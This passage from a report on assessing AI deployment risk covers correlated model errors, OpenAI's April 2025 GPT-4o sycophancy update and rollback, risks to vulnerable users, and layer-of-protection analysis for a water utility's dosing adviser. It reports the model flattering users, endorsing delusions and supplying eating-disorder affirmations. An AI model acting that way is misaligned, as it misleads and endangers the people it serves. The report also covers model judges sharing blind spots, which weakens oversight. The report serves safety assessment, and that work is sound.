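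Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as ability increases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although some of the answers may have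 been in the models' training data.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would have noticed that too. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find work and those who get offers have more to choose from.

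*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can also change drastically with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions in the sample. The 33% baseline, for instance, holds only if every wrong answer is equally tempting. Exam writers often include one that is more tempting than the others, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both missed.

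Whatever the cause of the agreement, the figures still matter to anyone who plans to use one model to check another. When both models are wrong, the check catches the mistake only if their answers differ. On the first leaderboard, it would catch 40% of these joint mistakes, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges also overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. OpenAI uses its own models to grade its deployment simulations, so the graders could share some of the blind spots they are supposed to find.

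### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. This fault reached all ChatGPT users of GPT-4o within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

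OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to a model that each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a training reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them.

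The tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

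Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they gave it and supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

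The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had it back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

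More tests of the same kind would not have prevented this. Sycophancy was not a rare failure that a larger sample would have revealed, and the comparison test measured users' approval, which a flattering model is good at winning. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

### Correcting every copy at once

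The same episode is also good evidence for central control. OpenAI reduced the problem for everyone within about three days of starting the release and removed it within about five. If a thousand companies had each trained their own sycophantic chatbot, fewer people would have used each one, but each company would have had to find and fix the fault separately. Human professions are slower still, since correcting a mistaken belief among doctors means reaching them one by one.

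OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in 2026, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff using it ran into failures that its tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

A central fix can't limit harm until somebody notices the problem. The flattery was obvious enough for users to complain within days, but a slightly wrong dose might go unnoticed for months. The fix also can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice, and it doesn't reach copies that people run from published weights. A hasty correction can give every user a new problem, because it goes out in the same way as the update that caused the fault. Releasing changes in stages reduces that risk if the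 developer measures the right thing at each stage.

At 5,000 failures a day, a fault that lasts five days causes 25,000 failures, and one that lasts six months causes about 900,000. An assessor can therefore ask how long the developer would take to notice a given failure, and how long it would then take to withdraw the model.

### When nobody can manage without the model

Withdrawing a model quickly is safe only if its users have an alternative. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, so nobody had to do without ChatGPT. If every available version had had the fault, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving a harmful model running and cutting off people who depended on it.

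Reliance can grow without anyone planning it. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than even a year earlier. OpenAI had not made this use a priority in its tests.

According to the water utility's deployment profile, operators can still calculate the chlorine dose by hand. That is true when the adviser is deployed, but three years later two of the six operators may have retired, and their replacements may never have done the calculation without help. The team will probably miss more of the adviser's errors, and an outage that was once a nuisance becomes dangerous. The utility might plan to borrow staff from a neighbouring utility in an emergency, but that won't help if the neighbour has come to rely on the same adviser.

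The utility can check this by switching the adviser off for a shift, with an experienced engineer standing by, and measuring how quickly and accurately the operators set the dose. If they can't do it, the utility should correct the profile and retrain the operators before it accepts another model update. The chatbot's developer can't run a drill on 20 million people, but after an unplanned outage it can ask its business customers which of them had to stop work.

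## Assessing risk to vulnerable users

The 20 million people who use the hypothetical chatbot each week differ in how well they can cope with a bad answer. Most people who get groundless praise for a business plan will ignore it or ask a friend, but someone in a manic episode may put their savings into the plan that night. An assessor therefore has to consider who uses a deployment as well as how many people do.

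Vulnerability is best understood as depending on both a person's situation and a product's design. A recently widowed man is probably at no special risk from a chatbot that converts recipe measurements, but he may be at some risk from one that remembers his wife's name, answers at three in the morning and tells him it has missed him. His situation can change within months and the developer can change the design overnight, so a fixed list of vulnerable groups soon goes out of date.

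Average test scores hide this kind of risk because each vulnerable group is small. Suppose that 0.15% of the chatbot's conversations are with someone who is considering suicide, and that it responds well in 80% of those and 99.9% of all others. Its overall score is 99.87%. If an update cuts the 80% success rate to 40%, failures in this group triple, but the overall score only falls to 99.81%. In a test of 10,000 conversations, a developer could easily mistake that drop for chance.

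A better assessment has five steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk.
2. Estimate how many users belong to each.
3. Test the product in long, realistic conversations.
4. Set limits that suit each group.
5. Measure what happens to people afterwards.

### Identifying the groups

The row for users in the deployment profile should pair each situation with the features of the product that make it risky. For the invented chatbot, the pairs might look like this:

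| Situation | Design feature | How harm could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Agrees readily and remembers earlier chats | It confirms a delusion and builds on it for weeks |
| Suicidal thoughts | Answers factual questions in very long sessions | It refuses a dangerous request early on but answers it later |
| Loneliness | Warm, and always available | It takes up time the person would have spent with other people |
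| Eating disorder | Sets diet targets and praises progress | It helps the person eat less |
| Under 18 | Adult settings by default | It gives sexual content or practical details about weapons |

The middle column is the most useful for developers because they can control how friendly the product is, but not whether its users are lonely. They can also use this column to decide when to repeat the assessment. For example, adding a memory feature changes the risk in the first row even if the same people use the chatbot.

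### Estimating how many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three of these groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a small percentage of users is a lot of people.

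| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows together represent fewer than three million people. At the same rates, the invented chatbot would have about 14,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 30,000 with signs of suicidal planning.

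OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve. The main difficulty is that a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. If exactly 0.07% of 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else would flag about 448,000 people correctly and 799,000 wrongly. A developer who counted the flags would get more than twice the true number. A detector can also miss people in serious trouble, because they may not type anything that reveals it.

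Even an exact count would not show whether ChatGPT causes any of this distress, because some people may open it when they are already in crisis. The conversation may then help them, harm them or make no difference, and the 0.15% figure is compatible with all three. To tell which occurred, researchers would need to know how the same people were doing beforehand and how similar people who did not use the chatbot fared over the same period.

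These seem to be the latest estimates OpenAI has published for its users as a whole. On 30 October 2026, it announced a Community Safety Report, but the first edition is due in early 2027 and will be about preventing violence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) adds that the report will cover the second half of 2026 and be updated every six months. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That number could rise because more users are dangerous or because OpenAI refers users more readily.

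### Testing in long conversations

OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations in each of the three areas. Clinicians help it write guides to good and bad responses, and an automated grader checks the model's answers against them. OpenAI also had clinicians compare answers from different models, and estimated how often the models fell short in real use. The three methods produced quite different results for the October 2025 update to GPT-5.

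| | Automated test score, before and after | Fall in bad responses on that test | Fall according to clinicians | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

Part of the gap arises because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. But an assessor who saw only the automated scores would probably be too optimistic. A score of 97% means that the grader found 97% of the answers consistent with OpenAI's guides. It doesn't mean that any given clinician would be satisfied with 97% of them, because clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. None of the three methods shows whether the person was safer afterwards.

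The scores can also understate everyday performance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Such tests are good for checking whether OpenAI has fixed a known problem but are less likely to reveal a new one.

Long conversations need their own tests because small risks add up. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 100 replies has about a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. That assumes a constant risk, but the risk may well grow as a model adapts to what the user has been saying for hours. OpenAI built a set of long conversations that it expected to go wrong and estimates that its models remained over 95% reliable on them. That is a good result on hard cases, but almost one in 20 could still fail.

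In a realistic test of the invented chatbot, the developer would switch on the memory feature and spread the conversations over several weeks. Some simulated users should begin by asking about homework or a recipe and mention their distress only in passing. The developer should also have people play some of the users, because in Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, results with simulated patients failed to predict how real people did. Clinicians could play these roles without putting anyone at risk.

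OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, but its Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for either, or for persuasion.

### Setting limits for teenagers and adults

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's design and its risks to users. He alleged that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, and that vulnerable people were encouraged into suicide as a result. According to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, he also accused the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and putting children at great risk. No court has yet tested these allegations.

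In a response quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it has built a more protective experience for minors, gives parents tools to monitor their children's use, and tries to predict users' ages. When it isn't confident of a user's age, it gives them the protective version.

That version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026 and is for users aged 13 to 17, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It behaves less like a friend, refuses sexual roleplay and can alert parents to dangerous chats. OpenAI is also adding a filter on practical details about weapons and security systems, even when the question seems harmless. The filter will sometimes block a useful answer for a teenager writing a crime story.

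The age prediction system estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18, and OpenAI says it now keeps checking as new signals appear. It can mistake teenagers for adults or adults for teenagers. Suppose a tenth of the invented chatbot's 20 million users are under 18, and its system recognises 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. It would leave 200,000 teenagers with adult settings and put 900,000 adults in the teenage version, where they would make up a third of that version's users. A stricter setting would catch more teenagers but misclassify more adults.

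An adult whom OpenAI misclassifies as a minor can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. This takes some effort and requires giving personal information to another business, which some people will reasonably refuse to do. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions the common assumption that making teenagers safer has to mean less privacy. Better systems may reduce the conflict, but they are unlikely to remove it while developers have to infer age from what people type.

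The objection that restrictions burden other adults is therefore a strong one, but its strength depends on the restriction. Let *p* be the probability that a user belongs to the group at risk, *H* the harm that a limit prevents if they do, and *B* the burden it imposes if they don't. The limit is worth applying when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If hiding details about weapons harms an adult a tenth as much as it helps a teenager, the developer should apply the filter whenever the chance that the user is a teenager exceeds about 9%. If a mistaken alert to parents does half as much harm as a correct one prevents, the developer should send an alert only when the chance that the teenager is in danger exceeds about 33%. Nobody can measure *B* and *H* precisely, but the formula shows why safeguards shouldn't all share one cut-off, since showing a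 helpline number to the wrong person does almost no harm, while calling the police can do a great deal.

Another option is to apply the same restrictions to every user. OpenAI is limiting what ChatGPT will tell people about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This avoids errors in predicting age, but it withholds those details from historians and journalists as well as from teenagers fixated on violence. A blanket restriction is easier to defend for a narrow topic like this than for frank conversations about sex or depression, which many adults have good reasons to want.

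Whatever the limits are, somebody has to check that they work. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families. In the tests, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, no alerts arrived. OpenAI disputes the findings. According to EconoTimes, it told the Associated Press that the testers may have done much of their work before the parental controls had fully taken effect. Repeating the tests on accounts several weeks old would help to settle the dispute. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, parents need to know that the controls take time to work fully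 after they link an account.

### Measuring what happens to users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to find out how chatbot use affects loneliness. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They then measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

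The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. Fang and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that people who used the voice versions did somewhat better, but they dropped that claim from the revised abstract. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

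The result for heavy users is the most open to the objection that distressed people seek out chatbots. The researchers took account of how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. Longer studies have a similar problem. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same final survey, so people may have become unhappy first and then withdrawn from their friends.

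In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect more directly by adjusting a model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for a month. Warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

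Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the model less as the month went on but were increasingly sad to stop using it. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when a warm version was combined with emotional topics. Some caution is needed because the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Still, the trial is good evidence that attachment depends partly on a chatbot's design and not only on who chooses to use it.

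Some people do benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, students with access to a well-being app had better moods and a larger drop in loneliness than those without it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. The benefit may depend on what the chatbot replaces. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial of 296 new university students, in which only those who texted another student became less lonely. A supportive chatbot did no better at reducing loneliness than a one-sentence daily journal, though it did ease negative moods. The researchers note that it might be more valuable to people with fewer chances to meet others, such as some elderly adults.

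Even if distressed people are just more likely to open a chatbot, its developer still has to respond well to them, but the right remedy depends on whether the chatbot contributes to their distress. Shortening long sessions makes sense if they make people lonely. But if lonely people choose long sessions because they have nobody else to talk to, shortening them may take away some comfort without making anyone less lonely.

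Little can be learned from these trials about the most serious harms, because the samples are too small. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a group of 981 people would include only one or two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many, but a developer with 20 million users could.

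The invented chatbot's developer could randomly give some consenting adults a less friendly version, then ask all participants a few months later about their mood, sleep and time with other people. It should plan the analysis for lonely users and heavy users in advance, and have clinicians ready to help anyone who struggles. It shouldn't use satisfaction as a substitute for these outcomes, because users can approve of a model that is bad for them, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement scores fell from 11 points after the first conversation to four by the twentieth.

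## Assessing use in critical infrastructure

The people most at risk from the water utility's adviser are the 300,000 who drink the water. They don't use the adviser, can't see its recommendations or switch it off, and few of them could change supplier. The adviser only has to read sensors and do arithmetic. No developer would set a capability threshold for that, and a more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes. The risk is large because the dosing pump can harm a whole town. People depend on power, transport, hospitals and payments much as they depend on water, so a modest model can carry a large risk in any of these.

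An assessor has to start from the worst consequence and work back to the model. The EU's AI Act classes some infrastructure uses as high-risk, but a utility can't tell from this classification how many safeguards it needs. Engineers in the chemical industry work this out using layer-of-protection analysis. Before using that method, the assessor has to establish what job the model does.

### Four roles for a model

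| Role | Example at the water utility | What stands between an error and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafts reports and maintenance schedules | Staff, who usually have days to notice |
| Advice to operators | Recommends a chlorine dose | An operator, then alarms and protection systems |
| Direct control | Sets the dose itself | Alarms and protection systems |
| Protection | Decides when to shut off the pump | Often nothing |

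Process engineers distinguished the last three roles long before language models existed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates giving operators information, controlling a process within its normal limits, and detecting a hazard and ending it. Risk mostly increases down the table, but office work can be more dangerous than it looks. If a model misplaces a decimal point while drafting an emergency dosing procedure, operators may follow the error two years later, when they have no time to question it.

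Companies and researchers have already tried several of these roles. In June 2026, the security firm Dragos launched an assistant that answers questions about equipment and threats for organisations that run power grids, pipelines and water systems. Human analysts make the final decisions, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). By contrast, *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which a language model itself changes the settings of a spray-coating machine. The design has no safety check between the model and the machine's controller, though its creators note that one could be added.

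A model's authority can also vary within a role. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial advisers, distinguishes a model that may only explain and recommend, one that may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and one that may act within fixed limits. Poor sensor data can reduce a model's authority, but the model can't gain any by claiming that the situation requires it. The framework also assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor but then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter. An action that fails any safety check gets no overall score, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for the failure. A recommendation to wait or call a supervisor can pass.

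### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with the other seven agencies. It places AI uses on a scale that runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot a failing generator, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

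The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for protection equipment, because the models can make things up. For direct control, they advise limiting what AI does without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They accept AI that advises operators, but warn that staff may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

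Several of their recommendations would suit the water utility. It can send sensor data out to the adviser without giving the adviser a standing connection into the control network. It can require the supplier, by contract, to report any sign that the model gives improper advice and to let the utility switch AI features off. It can set a minimum level of performance and return the plant to working without AI if the adviser falls below it. It can also log the adviser's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators don't confuse them with an operator's.

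None of this is compulsory, and some in industry want binding rules. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, asked CISA in October 2026 to issue a directive covering equipment that federal agencies own. The coalition pointed to recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. The weaknesses were ordinary, such as default passwords and devices that should never have been on the internet. They matter to anyone adding an AI adviser because an attacker who can alter the adviser's sensor data may not need to control the pump directly.

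In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), the chief executive of Dragos argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is monitoring the equipment involved. Dragos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a utility can easily check whether it is true of its own plant.

### How failures spread between services

A waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, a hospital needs water, and a power company needs data networks to coordinate repairs. A failure that spreads from one service to the next is called a cascading failure. Buffers such as fuel tanks and reservoirs usually prevent cascading failures, but they last for a limited time.

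Suppose the water utility has enough generator fuel for 12 hours and the hospital's tank holds enough water for 24 hours. A 30-hour power cut stops the water supply at hour 12, but the tank lasts until hour 36, so patients are unaffected if the utility restores the supply within six hours of the power coming back. A 40-hour cut leaves the hospital without water for at least four hours, and it may have to move patients. The second cut is only a third longer than the first but causes a different kind of harm, which an assessor who considers only a typical outage will miss.

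AI can make a cascade more likely by removing delays. CISA lists tighter coupling between automated actions as a source of cascading failure. For example, a power company's model might disconnect some customers to protect the grid, and a water utility's model might start every pump at once when the supply returns. Both models would be working as intended, but together their actions could trip the grid again. Using the same model at both companies adds another risk, because a storm that causes errors at the water utility may cause errors at the power company at the same time.

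Falling back on manual work helps only as long as people can keep it up. In a SANS Institute survey that the coalition cites, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The utility should therefore list the services it depends on and those that depend on it, and record how long each buffer lasts. It should also check whether the buffers share a supplier, because if the utility and the hospital both expect the same company to deliver generator fuel, at least one may not get it.

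### Counting the layers of protection

In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time and works out whether enough safeguards stand between them. There are four steps:

1. Set a target, which is the highest frequency anyone should accept for that consequence.
2. Estimate how often the cause occurs.
3. List the safeguards that could each prevent the harm alone, and estimate how often each fails when needed.
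4. Multiply the frequency of the cause by those chances of failure, and compare the result with the target.

Consequence weighting happens in the first step, where worse consequences get stricter targets. Suppose the utility accepts a day of bad-tasting water once in ten years, but a mass poisoning only once in 10,000 years. If the adviser made each kind of mistake at the same rate, 0.73 times a year, the safeguards would have to make the first about 7 times rarer and the second 7,300 times rarer.

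For the wrong chlorine dose, the invented figures work out as follows.

| Stage | Calculation | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser recommends a dangerous dose | 200 uses × 365 days ÷ 100,000 | 0.73 |
| Operators catch 90% and miss 10% | 0.73 × 0.1 | 0.073 |
| An independent shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.073 × 0.001 | 0.000073 |
| Target | | 0.0001 |

The deployment meets its target, with a poisoning about once in 13,700 years instead of once in 14.

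The international standard IEC 61508 divides protective functions like this one into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
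| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

An engineer finds the required level by dividing the remaining frequency by the target. Here 0.073 ÷ 0.0001 is 730, so the utility needs a shutdown function near the top of SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, including the sensor, logic and valve, so a supplier that advertises "SIL 2 software" has not shown that the shutdown system will work.

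The target is the least technical number in the calculation. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace such targets to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and public institutions should decide how much is acceptable. Starr also distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society. If a poisoning killed one in a hundred of the people who drink the water, each resident would have a one in a million chance of dying this way in any year under the target. That is a hundred times lower than the upper bound Starr proposed for nuclear power. But the poisoning would kill 3,000 people in the town at once, and residents may reasonably want a stricter target for that. A health regulator is better placed to set it than the utility or the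 model's supplier.

### When a safeguard doesn't count

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out for the layers of defence around language models. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a safety consultancy, gives four conditions for including a safeguard in the calculation. The safeguard must be independent of the cause and of the other safeguards, able to stop the harm, kept in working order, and tested well enough to justify its claimed failure rate.

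| Situation | Poisonings a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.000073 | Below it |
| Operators catch only half the errors | 0.000365 | 3.65 times too high |
| Operators don't count as a layer | 0.00073 | 7.3 times too high |
| The model can alter the shutdown system | 0.073 | 730 times too high |

The last row deserves the most attention because the adviser could become able to disable the shutdown system without anyone intending it. An engineer could ask it to draft new shutdown settings and load them without checking, or the utility could give it a maintenance account that also opens the shutdown controller. Once the model can change the settings, the same error could produce both the wrong dose and a shutdown limit that permits it. The utility must then remove the shutdown layer from the calculation, even if the equipment is as reliable as before.

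Large physics experiments keep safety systems separate from routine controls. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, the ATLAS detector at CERN has a redundant safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls.

A shared sensor can increase risk as much as shared controls. Suppose one in every thousand of the adviser's errors comes from a faulty chlorine sensor that the operators and the shutdown system also rely on. Those errors get past every layer of protection and cause 0.00073 poisonings a year, ten times as many as all the other errors combined. Adding a second sensor of a different type would help, but a better shutdown system that relied on the same faulty sensor wouldn't.

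Even a skilled operator may not count as an independent check on the control system. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), by an engineer at HSE's laboratory, explains how HSE judges claims that an operator does. The basic control system includes the operators' own actions, so an operator who sets the dose from the adviser's figure is part of the process that went wrong and can't automatically count as an independent check on it. HSE also rejects the claim if the operator relies on the control system's sensor or has other demands on their time. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies never count people as a layer of protection.

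Under these rules, the utility's calculation probably fails. One operator approves each dose, usually within two minutes, with the adviser's figure on the screen. To count a human check, the utility would need somebody with a separate sensor, enough time, a written procedure and a record of how often they catch mistakes. Even then, it should be careful about claiming that the check catches more than 90% of mistakes. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an operator's response to an alarm as a low-integrity safeguard if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. Above that, the alarm and the response have to meet the standards for a full safety system.

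A better model doesn't solve this either. Under the process industry's standard, an engineer can't claim that a basic control system causes dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 times a year. If the adviser counts as part of that system, the engineer can't claim credit for making it more than about eight times as reliable as it is now.

Britain's fuel industry relearned the value of separate protection after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Before the explosion, Chambers says, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risks. Afterwards, the industry added an electromechanical final layer of protection.

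### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The utility's calculation covers only the first kind of mistake, so the utility needs a separate calculation for heavy rain that the adviser fails to flag.

The fall from 90% to 50% in the example is invented, but experiments have found drops at least as large. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the AI was simulated and that these figures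 don't transfer directly to practice.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional, but physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the difference at 14 percentage points. Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce that loss.

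Other evidence points the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested people with no stake in the task or experts doing an unfamiliar one. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

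That is some comfort to the utility, whose operators are experts doing their own jobs. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, while the utility's six operators would each see one about every eight years. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, so I would not assume that expertise protects them for long.

The utility has better reasons to make checking easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The utility could show the raw sensor readings beside each recommendation, or have operators enter their own estimate before they see the adviser's.

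The utility also needs to measure the catch rate repeatedly. With the shutdown system working, operators have to catch at least 86% of errors for the deployment to meet its target. They caught 45 of 50 planted errors in the simulator drill, but their true rate could be as low as 78%, so the drill doesn't establish that they catch enough. If they kept catching 90%, the utility would need to plant roughly 350 errors to be reasonably confident that they do.

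### Whether language models fit these methods

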